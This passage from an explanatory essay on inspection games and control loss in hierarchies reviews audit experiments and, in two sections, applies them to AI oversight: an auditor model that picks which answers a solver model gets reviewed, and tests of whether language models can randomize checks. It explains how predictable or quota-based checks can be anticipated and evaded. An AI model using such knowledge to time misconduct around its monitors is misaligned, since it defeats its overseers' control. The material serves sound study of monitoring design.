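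The Portuguese result is the best evidence here that an extra tier can make a firm more efficient overall. It does not rule out control loss, because better problem-solving could outweigh some loss of effort or information. It also shows why lower revenue per employee in Ewens and Giroud's taller firms is poor evidence that people there work less.

### Studies that measure control more directly

William Ouchi's 1978 study of department stores, *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, examined how managers at different levels controlled their subordinates, distinguishing between watching their behaviour and judging them by results such as sales. Control by results passed down the hierarchy with less loss than control by watching behaviour. A sales figure means much the same to a director and a department manager, whereas each manager can decide how closely to watch people.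 But a manager may adopt a superior's methods without getting the work the superior wanted.

Delegation is also an imperfect measure of control. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) surveyed manufacturers about which decisions head offices leave to plant managers. Firms based in regions where people trust each other more delegated more. A head office that lets a plant manager hire staff has chosen to give up that decision. Control loss would mean that the manager hired people the head office had forbidden, or falsely told it there were no vacancies.

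Banks provide better tests because information about a loan has to pass through several people, and the borrower later repays or defaults. Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied a bank in Argentina where loans could need approval at up to five levels. Decisions made at higher levels depended less on the loan officer's subjective impressions and more on objective figures. This resembles the loss Williamson described, since an impression of a borrower's character is harder to pass on accurately than a debt figure. The shift could also reflect sensible caution if senior managers suspect that loan officers exaggerate.

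*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2018) examines a reorganization at a large Indian bank that made some branches more hierarchical. Those branches lent less, standardized their loans more and had worse repayment. But in places with more corruption, more hierarchical branches did comparatively well. An extra tier may therefore reduce the useful information a bank gets while making it harder for staff to lend to their friends.

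Evidence from Chinese local government points in a similar direction. Bo, Wu and Zhong (2020), in *Flattening of government hierarchies and misuse of public funds*, studied a reform that began reducing the number of tiers in 2003. Auditors then found more misuse of public money by counties. If control were simply lost at each tier, removing one should have reduced misuse.

Wider spans may explain the result. Suppose a province has ten cities and each city supervises eight counties. If the province supervises the counties directly, one supervisor oversees 80 counties instead of eight. Under the simple rule from Calvo and Wellisz's model, the chance that any one county is the next to be checked falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 80. Removing a tier would then weaken control unless the province also hired more inspectors.

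But auditors may have found more misuse because they looked harder or faced less local pressure. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* examines a 2016 pilot in which six Chinese provinces took over the budgets and staffing of city audits. Detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50 percent relative to other provinces. It also rose in cities whose auditors already held their jobs before the pilot, which suggests that stronger incentives and greater resources mattered more than new personnel. So better auditing alone can produce a rise of that size. To separate the two explanations for Bo and colleagues' result, researchers would need to know how much misuse auditors missed before and after the reform.

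### Depth and random inspection

These studies do not show that companies generally lose more control as they add tiers. Taller US firms are more profitable than similar flatter ones, and Portuguese firms produced more efficiently after adding a tier. The bank studies give better evidence of a loss, but the loss is of information rather than effort. The Chinese reform suggests that removing a tier can make misconduct worse, at least when it leaves supervisors with many more subordinates.

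None of these studies separates organizations that inspect at random from those whose employees know when to expect an inspection. This matters because Calvo and Wellisz predict different results for the two groups. Suppose half of all firms inspect at random and lose no effort when they add a tier, while the other half announce their inspections and lose 10 percent. A study that combined them would find an average loss of 5 percent, which describes neither group.

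A company with many similar branches could test the prediction by adding a tier of managers to randomly chosen branches and separately choosing which branches receive announced inspections and which receive random ones. It would need a measure of effort that branch managers could not influence, such as visits by researchers posing as customers. If Calvo and Wellisz are right, the extra tier should reduce effort in branches with announced inspections but not in those with random ones, provided that inspections are frequent enough and employees have enough to lose.

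## How often and when should an inspector check someone who adapts?

In the hierarchy models so far, the firm sets an audit probability and employees respond to it. Real inspectors also respond to what they find, so one who finds nothing wrong for months may start to skip checks, and employees may notice.

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides when to check, another party decides when to break a rule, and each adapts to the other. Game theorists first studied such games for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers a treaty that lets an inspector examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Michael Maschler developed the idea in 1966, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental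 monitoring.

### Why both sides have to be unpredictable

Suppose an employee gains 1 by breaking a rule unnoticed and loses 9 if caught. The inspector loses 1 for each check, and a violation does 20 of damage unless the inspector catches it.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Employee breaks the rule | Employee −9, inspector −1 | Employee +1, inspector −20 |
| Employee complies | Employee 0, inspector −1 | Employee 0, inspector 0 |

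If the inspector always checks, the employee complies and the checks are wasted. If the inspector then stops, the employee breaks the rule, which makes checks worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy.

The inspector's probability has to leave the employee with no reason to prefer either choice. At an audit probability of *p*, breaking the rule is worth

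(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

on average, which is zero when *p* is 0.1. The employee's probability must likewise leave the inspector indifferent. If the employee breaks the rule with probability *v*, a check saves 20*v* on average and costs 1, so *v* must be 1/20, or 5 percent. If violations were more common than that, the inspector would check every time, and if they were rarer, the inspector would never check.

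### Why a heavier penalty may leave violations unchanged

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the loss from being caught rises from 9 to 99, the inspector audits 1 percent of the time instead of 10, because that is enough to make the employee indifferent between following and breaking the rule. The employee still breaks the rule 5 percent of the time, because the inspector's payoffs have not changed. With fewer audits, the employee breaks the rule without being caught 4.95 percent of the time, up from 4.5.

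In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) proved this result for traffic police and drivers. He calls the usual view of penalties the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it assumes that policing, like rain, doesn't depend on what people do, when police may in fact patrol less if drivers slow down. He accepts that a heavier penalty may reduce violations at first, until the police adjust. Rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect as punishing them for breaking it, and in the long run only reduces enforcement.

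Violations in this game fall only if the inspector's gains or costs change. Halving the cost of a check would cut violations from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and leave the audit probability at 10 percent. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for this pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

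*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to AI training. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model selects which answers get a more thorough review. With payoffs like those above, the paper's formulas again give a 10 percent audit probability and 5 percent bad answers. If auditing a good answer reduced the auditor's payoff by a further 5, the share of bad answers would rise to 24 percent, because auditing would be worthwhile only if bad answers were more common.

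Training may never settle at these figures, because it changes models gradually and Agarwal and colleagues show that the balance between solver and auditor is generally unstable. They therefore had a controller keep adjusting both models' rewards. In a test with two small models, one writing programs and the other checking them, this reduced confidently wrong answers by as much as 52 percent. The result supports adjusting the rewards, but it does not show whether heavier penalties alone would have failed.

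### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the paradox with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another over 30 rounds, while the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft earned the thief 5 points. If inspected, the thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief.

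With these payoffs, the heavier penalty should reduce inspections from 83 percent to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent. Inspections fell much less than that, and theft fell more than inspections did. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people do not reason as game theory assumes.

The thieves' behaviour was quite sensible given how often the inspectors checked. Inspectors checked more than 20 percent of the time under the heavy penalty, which made theft unprofitable, and less than 83 percent of the time under the light penalty, which made it profitable. Most of the departure from theory could therefore come from inspectors who were slow to respond to the thieves' payoffs. Each penalty lasted only 15 rounds, so inspectors with years of experience might adjust further.

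Fines also deterred violations in an experiment in *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), but standard theory implies that they should in that version of the game. In theory, fines can deter violations when a larger fine gives the inspector more reason to check. For example, an inspector who keeps the fines gains more from each catch, so violations must become rarer before checks stop being worthwhile.

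In a more recent experiment, enforcers did the opposite of what Tsebelis describes. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One person could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detecting the theft, from 25 percent at a cost of 75 points to 85 percent at a cost of 750. When a participant had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities for higher penalties.

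Part of the reason may be that checks are wasted when the penalty is too small. With a penalty of 100 points, stealing gains points on average even at 85 percent detection (0.15 × 1,500 − 0.85 × 100 = 140), while with a penalty of 1,900, it loses points on average at 55 percent detection. But when a computer drew the penalty at random, enforcers did not check more at higher penalties, although the arithmetic was the same. They may have read a deliberately chosen penalty as a sign that someone took the theft seriously.

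The potential thieves could see the penalty but not the detection probability. On average, they expected the same detection probability at every penalty, so they did not notice the link that Friehe and colleagues found between penalties and checks. The enforcers were protecting a donation rather than earning a reward for each catch, so the experiment tests Tsebelis's game only loosely. Together, these studies give little support to the claim that heavier penalties leave violations unchanged, at least over the short periods they cover. They do confirm that inspectors change their behaviour when penalties change, so the audit probability may not stay the same.

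### What an inspector gains by committing to a rate

In the employee example, the inspector loses 1 on average whether or not they check, because a check costs 1 and skipping it leads to average damage of 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the inspector could fix the audit probability in advance at just above 0.1, the employee would expect to lose by breaking the rule and would always comply. The inspector would then lose only the average cost of the checks, about 0.1. A heavier penalty helps an inspector who can commit to a rate in this way. If the employee stood to lose 99, a probability just above 0.01 would be enough, and the inspector's loss would fall to about 0.01.

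The inspector is tempted to break the promise because every check is a waste once the employee complies. An employee who expects the inspector to notice this will start breaking the rule again. Maschler's solution was for the inspector to let a device like a roulette wheel decide whether to check, with probabilities the other side can verify. Inspection is still random because the inspector reveals the audit probability but not the result of each spin. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms and found that the other side still complies under reasonable assumptions.

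Calvo and Wellisz tacitly assume that supervisors can commit to checking, since supervisors in the simple version of their model keep checking even though everybody works. Superiors can make middle managers keep that commitment, but nobody checks the owner. Suppose the owner can't commit, and the managers directly below are therefore idle 5 percent of the time. Their subordinates face only 95 percent of the promised checks, and they all stop working because the wage *g*/*p* was only just enough to keep them working.

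The firm can prevent this by paying that tier about 5 percent more. Those subordinates then work all the time and fully supervise the next tier, so the loss does not spread further down. A lack of commitment at the top therefore adds a fixed cost but does not limit the firm's size.

The loss would be more serious if supervisors at every tier could skip checks unnoticed. Suppose the firm rewards supervisors for each idle person they catch, and employees at every tier end up idle 5 percent of the time. If only production workers' effort affects output, as Calvo and Wellisz assume, the firm loses 5 percent of its output however many tiers it has. If each manager's effort also multiplies output, as in Qian's model, the loss grows with every tier.

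Counting catches is also a poor way to hold an inspector to a promised rate. Suppose that checking a share *p* of people reduces the share who break a rule to 1 − *p*. An inspector who checks 20 percent of people catches 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of everyone, and one who checks 80 percent also catches 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes an authority that sees only the number of offenders its inspector catches. When two levels of effort produce the same number, the authority can obtain only the lower one, unless the inspector strongly wants to reduce crime. A heavier expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum monitoring that the authority can obtain.

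### When to use a limited number of checks

An inspector with a fixed number of checks must also decide when to use them. In Dresher's game, the inspector has *m* checks for *n* periods. The other side sees each check as it happens and wants to break a treaty once. Dresher assumed that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Let W(n, m) be the gain the violator can expect. With no checks left, the violator can safely break the treaty, so W(n, 0) = 1. With a check for every remaining period, the violator complies, so W(n, n) = 0. In between, the inspector chooses the audit probability *p* for the current period so that the violator gains equally by acting now or waiting. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, as before, this means

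1 − 10p = p × W(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × W(n − 1, m)

The left side is the average gain from breaking the treaty now, and the right side is the average gain from waiting, after which the inspector will have either the same number of checks left or one fewer.

With one check and two periods, the equation becomes 1 − 10p = p, so *p* is 1/11 and the violator's expected gain is also 1/11. Putting that into the equation for three periods gives 1 − 10p = p + (1 − p)/11, so *p* is 1/12 and the expected gain is 1/6. The inspector should therefore use the single check as follows:

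| Period | Chance of a check now, if the inspector still has it | Chance of a check in this period overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/11 | 1/12 |
| 3 | Certain | 10/12 |

The inspector usually saves the check for the end, because the treaty is unprotected once the check has been used. An inspector who picked each period with equal probability would do much worse, because the violator could wait for the check and then break the treaty without risk. The check would come before the last period two times out of three, so the violator's expected gain would be 2/3 instead of 1/6. A second check reduces the violator's expected gain to 1/111.

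Dresher's version made the loss from being caught equal to the gain from getting away with it, which gives chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) solved the game for other penalties and for violators who may act several times. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the other side plans, so the inspector can follow it without knowing whether any earlier violation succeeded.

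von Stengel builds on Maschler's finding that committing to the same schedule helps the inspector here too, because the other side then complies as long as any checks remain. In the three-period example, the other side violates the treaty only if the inspector uses the check early, which happens one time in six, and it is never caught. This outcome is better for an inspector who regards even a caught violation as a failure of the treaty.

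The violator still has an advantage because he can count how many checks the inspector has used. If the inspector could instead commit to deciding at random in each period, independently of earlier periods, with a chance of checking just above 0.1, the violator would never gain by breaking the treaty. This would take about 0.3 checks on average over three periods, less than a third of the fixed allowance that left the violator with a gain. But the inspector would need two or more checks about 3 percent of the time, so the treaty would have to set a rate of checks rather than a maximum number. Von Stengel suggests this as an extension.

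### When predictable or concentrated checks do better

Random checks work badly if the inspector spreads them too thinly. Suppose drivers on 100 stretches of road face the same payoffs as the employee, and the police have five patrols. If patrols are equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of meeting one on any stretch is 5 percent and everybody speeds. Edward Lazear pointed out in 2006 that the police would then do better to announce where the patrols are, since drivers would still slow down on those five stretches. He applied the same argument to schools. If a test covers too little of a subject to make pupils study all of it, telling them what it will cover at least makes them learn that part.

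The police can do better still by announcing 49 stretches and placing the five patrols among them at random. Drivers then have a 10.2 percent chance of meeting a patrol on each stretch, which is enough to stop speeding on all 49. Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd developed this argument for crackdowns in 2010 and applied it to police speed checks in Belgium. The crackdown works because drivers know which roads it covers but not where the patrols are. With 11 patrols, the chance would be 11 percent on all 100 stretches, so the police would not need to concentrate them.

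Predictable timing can also be better when evidence lasts. An auditor who counts the stock every tenth day will still notice that goods stolen on the second day are missing. Random timing matters most for behaviour that leaves no trace. An inspector who visits a kitchen every tenth day will find it clean that day but learn little about the other nine.

Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2020) studied inspections of a firm whose quality changes slowly with its effort. If the inspector mainly wants to know the current quality, regular inspections are best, because uncertainty builds up after each visit. If the aim is to keep the firm working, inspections should be random, since a firm that has just had a scheduled visit could relax. When both aims matter, the best plan may be a fixed period without inspections, followed by random ones.

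Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle found that the best timing also depends on the type of project. In their model, an inspection shows whether a worker has shirked since the last one. If work mainly brings a breakthrough closer, periodic inspections are best, because a shirker's project tends to last until the inspection, while a diligent worker may finish earlier and save the cost of inspecting. If work mainly prevents a breakdown, random inspections are best, because a shirker's project may collapse before a scheduled inspection could catch the shirking.

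### Can a language model choose at random?

These random schedules require an inspector who can be unpredictable, which is a practical problem if a language model decides which of another model's verdicts to check. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six models could choose sensible probabilities and then act on them. Anyone can download three of them (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and the other three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

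In the simpler task, Foster told each model to choose between two letters with given probabilities, such as 10 and 90 percent, and repeated the request many times in separate conversations. When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen and Gemma did so in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini did so in all of theirs. A model that behaved this way would check no verdicts if it were told to check each one with a probability of 10 percent.

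Showing the models their earlier choices made some of them follow quotas. When Gemma was told to pick a letter one third of the time, it picked that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions. Chance would produce only about 12 such sequences. A quota gets the average rate roughly right, but it recreates the weakness in Dresher's game, because anyone who can count the checks knows when none are left.

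Giving the models a random-number tool largely solved this problem. All six used it in nearly every decision, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

Foster also had the models play a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Raising the first player's prize for matching on one option should leave that player's probabilities at one half and change only the opponent's, for the same reason that a heavier penalty changes only the inspector's rate. But when the prize for one option was eight times the base amount, the models chose that option in at least 95 percent of replies, and people in an earlier experiment chose it 96 percent of the time. Some models worked out the correct probabilities and then did not follow them, including one that wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that it should in theory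 flip a coin.

The tool helped less in this game because the models did not always use it. Gemma drew a random number in only 7 percent of decisions when the prizes were unequal. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them with the tool available. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna.

Foster did not test the strongest current models, and the task was to choose one letter at a time, which differs from picking ten verdicts out of a hundred. But developers don't need to rely on a model to choose at random. Foster recommends setting the probabilities in advance when they are known and giving the model a random-number generator. Letting ordinary software draw the sample would be safer still, because the model would then only grade the verdicts it receives and could not skip the draw.

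## What happens to behaviour when the chance of an audit changes?

Random checks prevent misconduct only if people behave differently when the chance of a check changes. In the simple version of the Calvo–Wellisz model, behaviour changes abruptly at a certain audit probability, below which nobody works and above which everybody does. Experiments with road builders, taxpayers, call-centre staff and polluting factories found more gradual responses, and some people did not respond at all.

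### Auditing every village road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. The experiment raised the chance of an audit to 100 percent in 283 of the villages, where officials learned before construction began that the agency would audit their project.

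Olken measured theft by comparing each village's reported spending with an independent estimate of what its road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Even honest builders lose some sand and gravel, so the team built four short test roads to measure this loss.

In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The audits therefore prevented about 30 percent of the theft, although the standard error implies that the reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17 percentage points. Including smaller works such as culverts makes the result clearer, with a reduction of 9.1 points and a range of 0.7 to 17.5.

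The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. The agency audited one village in each participating subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, and audited the others only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Officials knew that the auditors would come, so these inspections were not random. The check worked despite the warning, because a thin layer of gravel is still thin months later.

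Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, mainly because audits seldom led to punishment. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of villages, but most problems were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or purchases without written bids, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

Suppose an official can steal 100 and will lose 400 if an audit proves the theft. If every audit produces proof, an audit probability above 20 percent makes stealing unprofitable. If only one audit in ten produces proof, stealing still earns 50 on average when an audit is certain (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400).

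The auditors' work had some value, because villages that did better on their administrative checklist also had less money missing. The auditors could see signs of theft that they could not prove. The results also went to a public village meeting, where officials risked disgrace. Theft fell the most, to about 6 percent of spending, where the village head faced an election within two years.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit probability of 50 or even 25 percent might achieve most of the benefit. If 25 percent achieved three quarters of the benefit, for example, audits would cost about $84 per village and prevent about $351 of theft. But the experiment compared only 4 percent with 100 percent, so it does not show how people respond to probabilities in between.

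### Misconduct that auditors do not look for

The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, compared with other villagers. For relatives of the project's head, the increase was about 14 points. These are large changes, since only 30 percent of surveyed households had someone working on the road for pay.

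Officials who could no longer steal as much may have given jobs to their families instead, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work properly. Olken thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but does not consider the evidence conclusive. A relative on the payroll still does some work, so this favouritism probably cost the villages less than the missing gravel had.

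In another part of the experiment, Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings where officials explain how they spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Since materials account for most of a road's cost, the total amount missing hardly changed. Olken argues that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal reason to check how much rock was delivered.

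Tax records show even more clearly that people cheat where they are not checked. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The working-paper version puts evasion at 0.3 percent of income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the government, and at 37 percent of income that only the taxpayer reports.

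Third parties report 95 percent of all income in Denmark. Out of every 1,000 kroner of income, taxpayers hide about 3 of the 950 that third parties report and about 18 of the other 50. Nearly nine tenths of the evasion therefore comes from the 5 percent of income that third parties don't report. The true share may be higher, because these figures include only what the auditors found.

A salaried worker who underreports income may be almost certain to get caught even with almost no chance of an audit, because the tax authority can compare the worker's return with the employer's report. The tax authority has no such report for a self-employed plumber's cash income. The published audit rate may be the same for both, but it is a good measure only of the plumber's risk of getting caught. More random audits would therefore change the plumber's behaviour much more than the salaried worker's.

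An earlier experiment in Minnesota found this pattern. In 1995, 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers received a letter warning that the authorities would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod compared their tax payments with those of people who received no letter. Low- and middle-income taxpayers paid more after the warning, and the effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. The letter had no statistically significant effect on people who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax during the year.

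### When a warning makes people report less

Among high earners in Minnesota who received the warning letter, however, reported tax fell sharply relative to that of high earners who received no letter. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests that these taxpayers regarded an audit as a negotiation.

Suppose the auditor will claim that a taxpayer owes 120, and that the two will settle halfway between that claim and the figure on the return. A taxpayer who reports 100 pays 110, and one who reports 60 pays 90. Normally, a suspiciously low figure might attract an audit, which is a reason not to report it. The letter removed that reason by telling people that an examination was coming anyway.

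This explanation fits the result, but the experiment does not establish it. A wealthy taxpayer who receives such a letter may also hire a better accountant, who finds legal deductions the taxpayer had missed. Either way, the warning reduced what high earners reported, so an authority that judged such letters only by their average effect could miss a loss among the people who owe the most.

The idea of a negotiation applies to other audits where the auditor must judge a disputed figure, but not to the Calvo–Wellisz model, because a check in that model leaves nothing to dispute.

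### The audit rate that people believe in

People can respond to the probability of an audit only if they have some idea of what it is. The year after the first audits, the Danish tax authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters increased self-reported income, and that a letter stating a higher probability had a larger effect. These taxpayers were responding to the stated probability, before any auditor had contacted them about the new return.

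Most employees never receive such a letter and have to judge the chance of an audit from experience. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor studied this in a 2002 paper, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. Staff at a company's call centres asked people for donations and could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company called some of the supposed donors back to check, and secretly varied how often it did this.

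A significant share of employees cheated more when checks became rarer, as the theory predicts. But many did not change their behaviour, and whether an employee responded was related to how well they thought the company treated its staff. Olken cites the same experiment as evidence that each further increase in the rate of checks deters less cheating than the one before.

Calvo and Wellisz's model leaves out people who work honestly whatever the audit rate. If half the people under an idle manager would have worked anyway, the manager's idleness does only half as much damage as the model implies. But the firm also gains less from supervising them, so it has less reason to pay for another tier of managers.

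The call-centre experiment cannot show how staff would have behaved if they had known the audit rate. The company changed the rate secretly, so some of the staff who did not respond may have been honest, and others may not have noticed the change. A firm that wants to deter cheating would need to tell them apart, because announcing a higher rate would affect only those who had not noticed.

### Do the effects last?

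Brazil's government chooses municipalities at random and audits how they have spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used this programme to study what happens after the auditors leave. Previously audited municipalities later had 8 percent less corruption and were 20 percent more likely to face legal action. The data cover 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

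The 8 percent in Brazil is the additional effect of having already gone through an audit. It leaves out whatever corruption the lottery prevents everywhere, since every municipality that could be drawn had a reason to behave. In Indonesia, Olken compared villages that expected an audit with villages that probably would not have one. The smaller percentage in Brazil therefore does not show that audits deter less corruption there than in Indonesia.

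When the government draws names at random, a past audit need not make another one more likely, but it can still change what officials expect to happen if auditors find something. Avis and colleagues fit a model of politicians' choices to the data and attribute most of the reduction to a greater perceived threat of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal action. This conclusion depends on the model as well as on the lottery.

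In Denmark, people whom the tax authority had audited also reported substantially more of their income the following year. Kleven and colleagues infer that being audited made people think detection was more likely. Some may also have learned from the auditor that certain income was taxable, which would have led them to report more even if they feared an audit no more than before.

People can also learn from an audit that they have little to fear. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied how much undeclared income an audit found. People complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one. Suppose a taxpayer hides 100 and expects an audit to find 80. If the auditor finds only 20, the taxpayer has good reason to hide more next year, even if another audit is just as likely.

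Any organization that does more checks by making each one more superficial runs this risk. An inspector who doubles the audit probability but halves the chance of finding bad work leaves the expected penalty unchanged, and the extra checks show more people how little an inspector finds. The laboratory result needs some caution, because participants play for small sums and learn about audits faster than taxpayers who are audited once in ten years.

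Olken's experiment was too short to show whether auditors become easier to bribe when the same ones return every year. Village officials may get to know them over time. Olken suggests rotating auditors often, or auditing less often with heavier punishments, so that the same auditor and official meet fewer times.

### Behaving well on the right days

Many air-quality monitors in the United States ran only once every six days, on a schedule that anyone could look up. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite measurements to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The air near these monitors was significantly worse on days when they were off.

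The difference was largest during periods of high pollution, when a city was more likely to break federal standards. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped organize the temporary improvement. The satellite data show that pollution changed with the monitoring schedule, but they cannot identify every driver or factory responsible.

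Such a schedule weakens the incentive to pollute less and also makes the official record misleading. Suppose a city cuts pollution by 6 percent on the one day in six that is monitored and does nothing on the other five. The monitors record a 6 percent improvement, but average pollution across all days falls by only 1 percent. A random schedule with the same number of monitored days would give an accurate average. It would also reduce pollution if the city then found it worthwhile to cut emissions every day, but not if the city stopped trying.

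Even when an inspection is unannounced, people know they are being watched once the inspectors arrive. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found this problem in their 2017 study of unannounced accreditation visits to US hospitals. Slightly fewer patients died during the weeks of these visits than in the weeks before and after.

The hospitals did not know when the inspectors would arrive, but staff could change their behaviour once the visit began. The rest of that week therefore resembled the announced supervision in Calvo and Wellisz's paper. The comparison suggests that the small chance of a visit in an ordinary week was not enough to make staff work as they did with inspectors in the building, though it does not show what they did differently.

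### Checking the checkers in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their measurements to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports the truth may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to get auditors to report more honestly.

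The two-year experiment included 473 factories. Roughly half kept the existing system, and the others had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, so that the factory could not make payment depend on the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
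- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' measurements received higher fees.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that only 41 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that were low enough to pass without looking too good.

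The estimates for all the pollutants together imply the following shares of readings within the legal limit:

| System | Auditors' reports | Engineers' measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Factories knew in advance when their auditor would visit, so some may have run their filters only for the audit. But they had this notice under both systems, so it cannot easily explain why auditors' readings were so much closer to engineers' under the new one.

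Duflo and colleagues also found higher pollution readings under the new system when they compared reports by the same auditing firm, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did so in the second.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study began.

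This experiment comes closest to the hierarchy that Calvo and Wellisz describe. The engineers re-checked one reading in five, the auditors became more truthful, and the factories below them polluted less. Control passed through a middle tier without anyone at the top inspecting every factory. The experiment had only one such tier, so it does not show whether the effect would hold across several.

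### Which part made the auditors honest?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so comparing the two groups cannot show the separate effect of each change. But the costs they report help rule out some explanations.

The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the average price under the old one. But an auditor who had previously invented readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to travel to the factory, collect samples and have them analysed. Higher pay made honest work affordable, but on average honest work was still no more profitable than keeping the extra money and continuing to invent readings, so something else had to make inventing them risky.

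The accuracy bonus was probably not enough either. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the most accurate half received 52,500. An auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top gained 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the 26,000 it cost to do the work properly. Costs varied between factories, so the bonus could have been enough for some auditors. Others must have had a further reason to be accurate, such as fear of losing their licence or their place in the scheme.

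The re-checks could have created that fear even in the first year, when a poor result carried no explicit penalty. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that the bonus made reports more accurate in the second year. That evidence is weaker than the main result because they did not assign the bonus at random, and other things may have changed between the two years.

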